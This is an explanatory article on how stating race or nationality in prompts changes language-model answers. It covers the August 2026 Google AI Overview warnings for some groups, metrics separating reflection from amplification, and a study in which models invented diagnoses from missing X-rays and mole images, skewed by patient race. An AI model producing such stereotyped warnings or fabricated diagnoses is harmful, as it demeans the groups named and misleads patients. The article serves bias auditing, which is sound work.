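# Stated Race in Prompts to Language Models: When Models Reflect Racial Stereotypes and When They Amplify Them

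## What can change when a prompt states a person's race?

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt states someone's race ("I am Black", "the applicant is Asian"), the model may recommend a different product, favour a different diagnosis or reach a different decision than it would without those words. Some of these changes follow a racial stereotype, and others go against one. A version of this problem reached the public through Google's search engine in August 2026, though most of the labels in that case named a nationality or religion rather than a race.

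### The Google searches of August 2026

Google places a machine-written summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, it appears automatically and users cannot turn it off. On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed a Reddit user's observation that searches about being alone with a member of certain groups produced emergency advice. For "I'm alone with an African", the summary began with advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if in immediate danger. It then said that being alone with another person is a concern only for someone who feels threatened, before again advising the user to leave or call for help. "I'm alone with an Indian" produced a similar answer. Drecksler (2026), in *Google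 says it is fixing AI Overviews*, summarised the same tests and added that "Pakistani" also produced the warning, while "Brit" produced a suggestion to offer tea and remark on the weather.

Religious labels also gave uneven results. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes circulated screenshots of Google's AI Overview in which the summary for a Muslim included advice to leave or call 911 if the user felt unsafe, while the summary for an Israeli described "an individual, just like anyone else". In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026), who researches search engines, reproduced the warning for a Muslim and got nothing comparable for a Christian or a Hindu. Mitra also noted that other users had reported harmful answers for other religions and identities.

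The French version of the story began on 23 August with a video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout, described in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) on the technology site Next. The comedian typed the French for "I am alone with an Italian" and got a summary with a line about enjoying Italian charm while listening to one's intuition. When the prompt said "Algerian" instead, the summary gave the police number by its second sentence. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Euronews, 2026) reported that accusations of racial bias had spread across the French media by 27 August.

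The newspaper *Charente Libre* ran the most detailed of these comparisons. It used AI Mode, a chatbot-like option inside Google Search that is separate from Google's stand-alone chatbot, Gemini. The sentence was always "Je suis seule avec un ..." ("I am alone with a ..."), and only the man's origin changed. Sébastien A. (2026), in *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police*, reported the answers:

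| Origin in the sentence | What AI Mode returned |
|---|---|
| Moroccan | Mention of an "uncomfortable situation", a question about whether the user felt threatened, two emergency numbers and a helpline for women facing violence |
| Algerian | Advice to head for a well-lit place or an open shop and to alert someone close, with police and rescue numbers |
| Nigerian | Advice to reach a public place or a room that locks, and a warning against sharing bank details, money or identity documents |
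| Spanish | A question about whether the user wanted to learn the language, chat, work or flirt, and a Spanish phrase for offering a coffee or a beer |
| Salvadoran | "An excellent opportunity" to discover another culture, with cooking, coffee and volcanoes as topics |
| Mexican | A question about whether the situation was romantic, friendly or professional |
| French | A romantic meeting or a first date as the likely setting |
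| Corsican | The possibility that the user meant a Cursinu, a Corsican breed of dog |

The answers do not divide neatly into Western and non-Western. "Salvadoran" got the warmest reply of the eight, even though El Salvador has long had a reputation abroad for gang violence.

The problem also appeared outside Google. When Next repeated the comedian's experiment on Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, Saliou found that all three seemed to favour the Western nationalities in the test and disfavour several African ones, though to varying degrees. All three presented *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous from the outset. Saliou attributed this to how common anti-Roma racism is, which is plausible, but the chatbots' answers alone cannot show where the association came from. *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* (Imperatrice, 2026) also repeated the test with several models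 and origins. A more systematic study appeared in the news a week later. Giskard, an AI safety company, had tested 23 models in ten languages, and every model reproduced harmful associations, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026).

In a post on X that Islam Channel quoted, Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and promised improvements. It added that results vary a lot from search to search and that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". Google told Futurism, the magazine that ran the first report, that the word "alone" had caused the warnings by tripping a safety flag. Drecksler wrote that the nationality searches returned neutral results after the magazine contacted Google, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach, a US city, still returned the warning.

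### What a question naming no group would have added

The examples that spread online compared one group with another but lacked a no-cue baseline, which is the model's behaviour when the prompt carries no racial or national signal. A control question such as "I'm alone with someone" would have provided one.

If the control had produced the same emergency numbers as "African", the warning would be the standard response to the word "alone", and "Brit" and "Spanish" would have removed it. If the control had produced small talk, "African" and "Moroccan" would have added the warning. The screenshots look identical in both cases, but an engineer would look for different faults. In the first case, the fault would be a safety response that is triggered too readily and that some labels switch off. In the second, it would be an association between particular groups and danger.

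Google's explanation predicts that the control would have drawn a warning. The Virginia Beach result fits, since that label names neither a race nor a foreign country. It is thin support, though. "Virginia Beach" is still a label, and the search came after Google's answers had begun to change. The explanation is also incomplete even if it is true. The word "alone" occurs in the sentence about the Brit just as it does in the sentence about the African, so it cannot by itself account for the difference between the two answers. And a flag for physical danger would hardly produce advice about bank details. That advice matches a familiar stereotype about Nigerians and online fraud, and nothing in the user's sentence concerned money. (It came from AI Mode and not from an AI Overview, so the two products may have gone wrong in somewhat different ways.)

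A single search per group is also weak evidence because results may vary from one search to the next. Mitra thought it almost certain that they differed by place, time and user, and possible that Google was picking answers at random from the model's output instead of always taking the most likely one. If the warning appeared in half of all searches regardless of the label, one search for an African and one for a Brit would, by chance, produce a warning for the African and none for the Brit a quarter of the time, and people are more likely to share that result than the others.

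Chance seems unlikely to explain the whole episode, because separate testers using two languages and several products kept finding warnings for African nationalities and pleasantries for European ones. But the testers knew what they were looking for, and measuring the size of the difference would require repeating the searches and counting the warnings. A count would also test Google's remark that the warnings were not unique to any one group, though that could be true even if they appeared far more often for some groups than for others.

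### Why one word can move the whole answer

A language model works by prediction. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × ...

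The vertical bar means "given". A model conditions on its prompt, which means that everything to the right of the bar enters the calculation. No separate step removes words that are irrelevant to the task. A model has to learn to give such words very little weight, and it may learn this for some tasks and not for others. In the French sentence, for example, the last letter of *seule* ("alone") makes the word feminine and so shows that the writer is a woman. This is probably why the answer about the Moroccan included a helpline for women.

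Small differences in probability can produce large differences in text. Suppose, in an invented example, that an answer has a 45% chance of opening with "If you feel unsafe" after one racial label and a 55% chance after another, and that the only alternative is a friendly opening. If the system always picks the most likely opening, answers about the first group will always start with the friendly one and answers about the second with "If you feel unsafe". If it samples according to these probabilities instead, both groups will get a mixture, with the friendly opening slightly less common for the second. In either case, the rest of the answer depends on the opening, and a police number is likely to follow "If you feel unsafe".

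How much a label can change a model's response depends on the rest of the prompt. "What is 17 times 23? I am Black" has one correct answer, and the label can do little to change it. "I am alone with a Moroccan" contains no question, so many responses are plausible, from language tips to a call for help, and any word that makes some of them more likely can determine which one the model gives.

In search summaries, a label can change which web pages the model receives as well as how it continues from them. Both AI Overviews and AI Mode combine information from across the web, as Common Sense Media notes, and such systems usually fetch pages first and feed their text to the model along with the question. A month earlier, users had complained about the different style of Google's answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor, and Google blamed the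 websites behind the answer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). In the August case, the revised answer about being alone with a Muslim reportedly called it "completely normal" and also mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews, so news coverage of the fault had probably entered the source material.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next at each point in an enormous collection of text. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and also which words tend to appear near the name of a group. Census tables, crime reports, jokes, novels and essays against racism all influence those associations. In post-training, developers train the model further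 on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. Post-training may suppress a stereotype, miss it where no rater thought to look, or overcorrect so that the answer is skewed in the opposite direction. It can also make the model offer emergency numbers at any hint of distress. That would fit Google's mention of a safety flag, although the flag could equally be separate software that screens the search.

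### Where race enters a prompt

Stated race is a racial label in the prompt. Implied race is a signal from which a reader might guess someone's race, such as a first name common among Black Americans, a sentence in African American English, or membership of a historically Black fraternity. The two need separate tests because a model may do well with one and badly with the other. Developers can train a model to be careful around the word "Black" more easily than around thousands of names. A name also hints at age, class and region, which may partly explain a change in the answer. An explicit label does not guarantee caution, since the August searches named the group and still returned stereotyped answers.

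A prompt may state the race of the user ("I am Black. How should I invest 5,000 dollars?") or of someone the model has to judge, such as a patient, a job applicant or a defendant. It may also state the race of someone the model has to invent, such as a nurse in a short story or a survey respondent whose opinions a researcher wants to simulate. What counts as a good answer depends on whose race is stated. Race is usually irrelevant to the investment question, but a doctor who is considering sickle cell disease has some reason to think about ancestry. A simulated survey that gave Black and white Americans identical opinions on every subject would be inaccurate, because their real opinions differ on average. The Google searches are closest to the cases of judgement, because giving the user an emergency number amounts to a verdict on the other person in the room, even though the user didn't ask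 for one.

Adding a racial label to a prompt can have four results. The model may answer as it did without the label (no change). It may treat two groups differently by about as much as they differ in the real world or in the training text, whichever the researcher uses for comparison (reflection). It may exaggerate that difference (amplification), or its answer may move away from the stereotype (reversal).

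"No change" is hard to defend for the groups that repeatedly drew warnings in tests. Critics of Google could reasonably call the answers racist on their face, since a person's nationality is no reason to call the police. Whether the model amplified a stereotype is a separate question that screenshots can't settle. Answering it requires knowing how often the warning appears for each group and how often the model's training text links that group with danger.

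## When does a model amplify a stereotype, and when does it only reflect one?

Researchers can compare a model's answer about a stated group with its answer when the prompt states no group, with real-world differences between that group and others, or with how often the group and the answer appear together in the model's training text.

The baseline shows whether the label changes the model's answers, but not whether the model exaggerates, because the baseline contains no information about how large the difference between the groups should be. Judging exaggeration requires one of the two outside references, the world or the training text. The same answers can be exaggerated relative to one and not relative to the other.

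### Cue effect, group gap and amplification

Take two groups, A and B, and a question to which the model replies either that a person has some trait or that the person doesn't. Let m(A) be the share of replies that attribute the trait when the prompt states group A, m(B) the share when it states group B, and m(0) the share when it states neither. Let r(A) and r(B) be the rates in the chosen reference, with the groups named so that r(A) is the higher of the two. Then:

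cue effect for A = m(A) − m(0)

group gap in the model = m(A) − m(B)

reference gap = r(A) − r(B)

amplification = [m(A) − m(B)] − [r(A) − r(B)]

If the last line is near zero, the model reflects the reference, and if it is clearly positive, the model amplifies. A negative result can mean either that the model's gap kept its direction but shrank, or that it reversed, so that the model attributes the trait more often to B. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calls the first case dampening and the second reversal. That study starts from the same subtraction, with real-world survey data as the reference, and its ten models amplified some differences, dampened others and reversed others.

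An invented example shows how the quantities come apart. Suppose 30% of group A and 20% of group B have the trait, and A makes up 20% of the population. Across everyone, the rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%. A calibrated model, meaning one whose rates match the real ones, will therefore attribute the trait 22% of the time when the prompt says nothing about group. Here are three models that share this baseline and differ only in what they do with the label:

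| Answers for A and B | Cue effect for A | Cue effect for B | Group gap | Amplification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | +8 points | −2 points | 10 points | 0 points | Reflection |
| 60% and 10% | +38 points | −12 points | 50 points | +40 points | Amplification |
| 15% and 25% | −7 points | +3 points | −10 points | −20 points | Reversal |

In the first row, the words "I am a member of group A" raise the rate by more than a third, from 22% to 30%, but the model uses this information without exaggerating it. A cue effect is therefore not by itself evidence of amplification. A model can also amplify a stereotype when the cue effect is small. If it already assumed group A by default when asked about this trait, it might answer 58% with no cue, 60% for A and 10% for B. The label "A" would then change its answer by only 2 points, but the amplification would still be 40.

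The size of a cue effect also depends on how common the group is. For a calibrated model, with s as A's share of the population, a little algebra gives:

cue effect for A = (1 − s) × [r(A) − r(B)]

With s at 20%, that is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If A made up 80% of the population instead, the same 10-point group gap would produce a cue effect of only 2 points for A, because the baseline would already consist mostly of A. So where Black and white Americans really do differ, "Black" should move a calibrated model further from its baseline than "white" does, and it would be a mistake to call the larger cue effect a bias. The group gap doesn't have this problem, because the baseline cancels out.

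The choice between subtracting rates and dividing them can also change whether a model appears to amplify a stereotype. If the reference rates are 30% for group A and 20% for group B, and the model's rates are 12% and 4%, the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8 but the ratio grows from 1.5 to 3. The model then amplifies the gap as measured by the ratio, but not as measured by the difference. For a rare disease, where every rate is a fraction of a percent, the ratio is probably more informative.

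Whether a model amplifies a stereotype also depends on whether the system samples its answers or always gives the most likely one. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have some trait, and a model has learned exactly those probabilities. Sampled answers will reproduce the 20-point gap on average. If the system always gives the most likely answer, it will attribute the trait to everyone in A and no one in B, which is a gap of 100 points. This amplifies the difference by 80 points even though the model's probabilities are correct.

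Papers also define "amplification" differently. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested a language model trained on hospital notes and classed a result as amplification whenever the model's difference between groups ran in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes. For example, "refused" appears about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients (15.38 against 7.75 times per 10,000 tokens), yet the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man in the same sentence, which is a reversal by the subtraction above. Of the 32 statistically significant differences in the audit, 21 ran opposite to the notes, so a reader who took "amplification" in its ordinary sense would wrongly conclude that the model had mostly exaggerated the differences in the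 notes.

### How the measure began, with photographs

The idea of subtracting one gap from another comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied models that look at a photograph and name both the activity and the person doing it. For each activity they computed a bias score, where c is the number of images with that combination:

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

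In the training labels the score for cooking was .66, so about two thirds of the people cooking were women. In the model's predictions for new photographs it was .84. To get an overall figure, Zhao and colleagues took every pairing in which a gender had more than an even share of an activity, and averaged the change:

mean amplification = (1 / number of activities) × sum of [b in predictions − b in training labels]

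The average amplification was 0.050 over 212 verbs and 0.036 over 66 kinds of object in a second collection of photographs. Only 45.75% of the verbs showed amplification. It was stronger where the training data were already lopsided, averaging 0.072 for verbs with a score of at least 0.7 for either gender. The experiments dealt only with gender, though according to a footnote the approach would also work for racial or ethnic groups.

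This bias score starts from the activity and measures predictions about the person's group, whereas the worked example started from the group. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that confusing these two directions can lead engineers to look for the wrong fault. Men made up 70% of the people in photographs with a keyboard, but 83% in the model's predictions. The model might have been predicting keyboards that weren't there when the person was a man, or predicting that the person was a man when there was a keyboard. Measuring the two separately showed that the fault was the second. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men (0.20% of the time, against a true 0.32%), but predicted men too often in photographs with a keyboard (78% against 70%).

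Wang and Russakovsky found other faults in the older score. It ignored negative associations, so with three groups a model could distort two of them and still score zero. It also compared each gender's share with 50%, although the photographs contained about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the oven pictures, and this counted as a link between men and ovens even though men were less common there than in the whole collection. Part of the original finding also depended on a cut-off at which the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that the two figures matched, amplification on the object task fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

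Their replacement has one version for each direction:

group to trait: Δ = P(predicted trait | group) − P(true trait | group)

trait to group: Δ = P(predicted group | trait) − P(true group | trait)

Each Δ keeps its sign if the group and the trait occur together more often than chance would produce, and has its sign flipped if they occur together less often. The metric averages the results over all pairs. With two groups and one trait, the group-to-trait version is half the amplification defined earlier. The model that answered 60% and 10% overshoots by 30 points for A and undershoots by 10 for B, so its average is 20, half the earlier figure of 40. Later work has kept the subtraction and the two directions. *DPA* (2024) restates the directional formulas for a newer metric, and *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) subtracts the gap in the training data from the gap in a model's output to study automated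 scoring of students who are learning English. In five datasets, the scoring model widened the existing gap in top marks by 3.4% to 9.0%.

A prompt that states a person's race tests what a model infers about traits from the group. Asking a model to invent patients with a given disease, and counting the races it chooses, tests what it infers about the group from a trait. These tests have different correct answers, and a model can amplify a stereotype in one but not the other. In the worked example, 6 people in every 100 are members of A with the trait and 16 are members of B with it, so members of A should be 6/22, or 27%, of the invented people with the trait. A model could correctly answer 30% for A and 20% for B when told the group, and still choose A for 60% of the people it invents with the trait.

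Training rewards a model for matching its data, so it is not obvious why a model would exaggerate the patterns in that data. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied this question with an artificial problem in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They sorted images into two classes, then formed two groups by inverting some images and leaving the rest alone. Inversion was unrelated to what an image showed, so they could set the correlation between group and class to any strength, for example by inverting 20% of one class and 80% of the other.

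The models could not amplify a correlation that was absent from the data or already perfect. Between these extremes, they consistently exaggerated the correlation, and generally did so more as it grew stronger. Models trained on very little data amplified it less, probably because they never learned it properly. Amplification was greater with medium-sized training sets and fell again as the sets grew.

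The difficulty of the task seems to have mattered most. In another experiment, Hall and colleagues blended two pictures into one image, one showing the class and the other the group. The models reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture dominated the blend. The researchers' explanation is that a model uses whichever signal is easier to recognize, and relies on group membership until it has learned something better.

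By that reasoning, stating a patient's race should make amplification likely, because the word "Black" is easy to recognize and diagnosis is hard. But this is an analogy, since Hall and colleagues tested only image tasks with two classes and left language modelling to future work. Post-training may also weaken the parallel, because developers can easily train a model to disregard a label that it easily notices.

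### What free text takes away

The photographs came with correct labels, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have had zero amplification. Most prompts to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of a sentence about someone going on a walk, with a blank where the person should be. Many words would fit, so the researcher has to decide what the model *should* have produced on average.

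That decision can settle the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model called FitBERT fill in pronouns for a set of occupations, and then measured its amplification against four references:

| Reference | Amplification from occupation to pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Equal shares for "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| Counts from English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
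| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

FitBERT's outputs were the same for all three references with two pronouns. The model amplified strongly when measured against equal shares, but not at all when measured against the actual American workforce. The workforce result is an average in which two effects roughly cancelled out. The model favoured "he" across occupations, which exaggerated the male share in some and understated the female share in others.

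Researchers also have to turn free text into data before they can calculate a difference. An image model outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "cooking", but a chatbot may write four paragraphs that hint at a trait, deny it or treat it as a possibility. A person or another model must then decide which answers count. Plečko, for example, had language models write short stories about people of a stated race and used a second model to extract each character's income and habits. If the second model reads stories about Black and white characters differently, its bias affects the result.

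A more basic obstacle to comparing a model's output with its training text is that companies rarely disclose the text. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) compared the output of OpenAI's GPT-4 with RedPajama, a public collection that imitates the training data of a different company's model. RedPajama probably overlaps a great deal with GPT-4's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much. And if a chatbot exaggerates an association, the comparison alone can't show whether the exaggeration came from how the model learned from the text or from its post-training.

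Comparisons that use the label "white" are harder to interpret because writers in English often mention that someone is Black but not that someone is white. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, had models judge the tone of sentences that were identical except for the racial adjective. Most of the models they had trained for the task mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the adjective was "white". Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is real hostility to white people and suspect that the models misjudge phrases such as "white president" because they are unusual in ordinary text. If so, part of any gap between "white" and another label may come from the unusual wording rather than from a stereotype about either group.

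### When the world and the text disagree

Even a complete copy of the training text would not be a substitute for facts about the world, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen, a pattern researchers call reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers leave likely events unstated and discuss unusual ones at length. A model that learned only which words occur together would absorb this distortion. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which small models made the distortion worse. It tested models on the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones can partly overcome it. This improvement may not extend to the habits of racial groups, which are harder to get right than the colour of a banana.

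Hansen and colleagues searched RedPajama for mentions of 18 diseases and noted any racial term within a window of 100 words. Only about 8% of the mentions had one. Of the racial terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 37.7% referred to white people, who make up about 58%. Some of the excess may be spurious, since "black" is also a colour. Hansen and colleagues also point to the habit of treating white as the default and not mentioning it. Whatever the causes, a model that matched these proportions would describe far too many Black patients.

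The same model can therefore amplify a stereotype relative to the world and dampen it relative to the training text. In the earlier example, 30% of A and 20% of B have the invented trait. Suppose the training text attributes it to 50% of the members of A it describes and to 15% of the members of B. A model that answers 40% and 15% has a gap of 25 points, which is 15 more than the 10-point gap in the world and 10 less than the 35-point gap in the text. A patient or a job applicant has reason to care about the comparison with the world, since it concerns whether the model misdescribes people. An engineer needs the comparison with the text to learn whether the training process added a bias or only passed one on.

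Real-world statistics may themselves result from unequal treatment, which complicates using them as the reference. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own comparison with US population data. Arrest figures, for example, depend on where the police look as well as on who breaks the law. The reference also has to match the prompt. If the prompt gives someone's age, education and income along with their race, the right comparison is with people of the same age, education and income. The racial gap among them may be smaller than the overall gap, or even be reversed.

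Some answers can't be checked against real-world statistics. No statistical office publishes how often being alone with a Moroccan leads to an emergency, so Google's warnings can only be compared with the training text.

### What reflection leaves unsettled

A model can be unfair without amplifying bias. Hall and colleagues note that an amplification score of zero means only that the predictions are as biased as the data. Wang and Russakovsky give an example involving race from COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. When they compared its predictions for two racial groups, amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet at every realistic cut-off, the groups differed widely in how often the tool gave that label to people who did not reoffend. The training labels for such tools typically come from arrest records, so it is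 doubtful that predictions should match them at all.

Another objection would apply even if the data were perfect. *The rational impermissibility of accepting racial generalizations* discusses an incident from the memoirs of the Black historian John Hope Franklin, in which a woman at a club mistook him for a member of staff. If most of the Black people in the building worked there, her guess was likely to be correct. Some philosophers accept that the guess was rational and look for a moral fault in it, while the paper argues that accepting some generalisations of this kind is irrational too. Neither side thinks better statistics would have solved the problem. If the club had employed more Black staff, her guess would have been more likely to be correct but just as insulting to Franklin.

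How far this applies to a language model depends on its task. In a simulated survey, reflection is the goal. A user who states their race and asks for advice is in a position more like Franklin's. In the worked example, 70% of group A don't have the trait. A model that assumes a particular member has it because of the label makes the same kind of guess as the woman did, however accurate its overall rates are.

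## How is a prompt that states race compared with one that does not?

Researchers usually start with a minimal pair, two prompts that are identical except for the cue under test. They send both to the model many times and compare the answers. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, used this method with prompts asking for a diagnosis from a medical image that didn't exist. An image can also be missing in practice, when a scan fails to reach the model in a hospital's software. The task suits the method because, without an image, the model has little to go on except the description of the patient.

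### A diagnosis without an image

Vohra told the models that each prompt had one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis of "my" chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. The neutral prompts contained nothing about the patient. The other 12 conditions added a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man," using every combination of two ages (32 and 65), two sexes and three racial labels ("white", "Black" and "brown"). Three models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered each prompt 100 times, for a total of 11,700 answers.

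The right response is to point out that there is no image. Models had to answer by filling in a form but could leave the diagnosis field empty. Vohra counted an empty field as a refusal and treated refusal as a possible answer, alongside melanoma or pneumonia. Claude refused in all 300 of its neutral runs, so if Vohra had discarded refusals, there would have been no neutral answers to compare Claude's other answers with.

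Claude's answers shifted most for a 65-year-old white man who asked about a mole. It diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 94 of 100 runs and refused in the other 6. The shift depended on age and sex as well as race. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 5 runs for a white woman of the same age, mostly refused for a 32-year-old white man, and always refused for a 65-year-old Black man. If Vohra had averaged over age and sex, the rate of melanoma diagnoses for white patients would have been about 25%, which isn't close to the rate for any one group.

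### One number for a whole set of answers

When a model moves between many diagnoses, the rate of any single one misses part of the change. Vohra therefore used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares each distribution, P and Q, with their average, M:

M(x) = [P(x) + Q(x)] / 2

JSD = ½ × Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ × Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)]

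The sums run over every possible answer x, including refusal, and an answer with probability zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

For Claude and the mole, P is the neutral condition (100% refusals) and Q is the 65-year-old white man (6% refusals, 94% melanoma). The average M is then 53% refusals and 47% melanoma, so:

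sum for P = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.53) = 0.916

sum for Q = 0.06 × log₂(0.06 / 0.53) + 0.94 × log₂(0.94 / 0.47) = −0.189 + 0.940 = 0.751

JSD = (0.916 + 0.751) / 2 = 0.834

This was the highest value in the study. The JSD scale isn't proportional to percentages. Claude also diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 43% of the chest X-ray runs for a 32-year-old Black man, but that shift from refusing in every run gives a JSD of only 0.26.

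JSD also has no sign, so a high value can't show whether a label moved the answers toward a stereotype or away from it. If Claude had diagnosed melanoma in 94% of the neutral runs and refused every time for the white man, the JSD would again be 0.834. Finding the direction of the change requires comparing the rates themselves.

### The effect of a race and the effect of any description

GPT-5.4 behaved differently from Claude. It produced diagnoses for all 12 patients and all three kinds of image. These were its most frequent diagnoses for the chest X-ray:

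| Label | Man, 32 | Woman, 32 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Pneumothorax (collapsed lung), 54% | Sarcoidosis, 53% | COPD (a chronic lung disease), 41% | Hiatal hernia, 43% |
| Black | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 34% | Sarcoidosis, 34% |
| Brown | Sarcoidosis, 31% | Sarcoidosis, 30% | Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), 18% | Pulmonary oedema, 19% |

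In the neutral condition, GPT-5.4 refused 89% of the time. Its most frequent diagnosis was pneumonia, at 7%, and it never named sarcoidosis.

The description "32-year-old Black woman" raised the rate of sarcoidosis by 77 points over the neutral condition, and "32-year-old white woman" raised it by 53. The gap between the two women is 24 points, less than a third of the 77-point shift, so it would be misleading to report the full shift as the effect of race. Among the young men, the gap is at least 31 points, because 54% of the white man's runs went to pneumothorax, leaving at most 46% for sarcoidosis.

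A study needs to compare prompts that state race both with a neutral prompt and with each other. GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in 11% of X-ray runs with the neutral prompt, which did not describe the patient, but in 34% of runs when the description included "brown", 55% with "white" and 64% with "Black". A study that compared only Black and white patients would have missed most of this increase. Comparing groups isolates the effect of race because the prompts give the same age and sex.

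The neutral prompt is not quite a no-cue baseline for race either, because it omits age and sex as well as race. Vohra didn't include the proper baseline, "I am a 32-year-old woman", so we can't tell how much of the 53% for white women came from the word "white". A prompt without demographic details also isn't racially neutral. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found that models' default ratings of texts were closer to those of white people than to those of Black people.

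Vohra concedes that the experiment can't separate a bias learned in pretraining from a calibrated estimate of how common each disease is. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, and melanoma among older white men, so either explanation would shift the diagnoses in the same direction. Prevalence seems to explain the direction of the shifts better than their size. Most moles are harmless even at 65, and sarcoidosis is rare in every group, so an estimate based on prevalence alone would not reach 94% or 53%. Both models also invented findings from a scan they had never received, which is an error whatever the patient's race.

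### Noise floors

Two sets of answers would differ somewhat even if the label had no effect, because sampling is random and even a harmless change of wording can shift the answers. The size of this difference is the noise floor, and the label's effect has to be distinguishable from it. This comparison is essential with Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), because JSD can't be negative and random differences always push it above zero.

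Vohra planned to measure the floor by rewording Claude's neutral X-ray prompt in three ways, but Claude refused every version, so the floor was zero and uninformative. For each model, Vohra then reworded the prompt for the patient for whom that model most often invented diagnoses. The largest JSD between any two wordings was 0.079 for Claude, 0.043 for GPT-5.4 and 0.015 for Gemini. The demographic effects on the same prompts were 10.5, 13.9 and 3.0 times as large, respectively. Gemini's multiple means little in practice because Gemini refused almost everything and its largest demographic effect was only 0.045.

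A further test weakens the result for Claude. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in the prompt from the 65-year-old white man, Claude went from diagnosing melanoma in 94% of runs to refusing in all of them. This one-word change removed an effect more than ten times the size of the noise floor. GPT-5.4's answers barely changed with the same substitution. For a 65-year-old brown woman, it diagnosed seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in 62% of runs with "mole" and 65% with "lesion".

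A mole is one kind of lesion, so the two nouns don't mean exactly the same thing. Vohra also tried the swap on only one patient per model, so Claude might still favour some diagnosis for a different patient with a "lesion". Even so, the study's most striking number would not have appeared if the original prompt had used the other noun, and a noise floor covers only the rewordings a researcher tries.

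Variation between identical runs can also be large enough to hide a real effect. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a clinical AI agent work through 16 invented cases ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs of the same case. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

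Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the decision changes when the patient's race or sex changes. It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why that doesn't follow. For a yes-or-no decision:

expected flip rate = average floor for the two groups + (difference between the groups' rates)²

Suppose a model prescribes an opioid in 50% of runs for a white patient and 60% for a Black patient. Two runs for the white patient will disagree 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time, and two for the Black patient 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so randomness alone produces an average flip rate of 49%. A run for the white patient and a run for the Black patient will disagree 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% of the time, so the 10-point gap in treatment raises the flip rate by only one point. Subtracting one group's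 prescription rate from the other's avoids this problem because it preserves the direction of the difference and lets random flips cancel out.

Researchers can also remove some of the noise in advance. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared each patient with a white man on the same case, using the same seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). Their first experiment, with four models and six cases, found no statistically significant difference between groups. But they calculated that their tests could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so the result does not show that the models treated the groups equally.

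### Placebo descriptors

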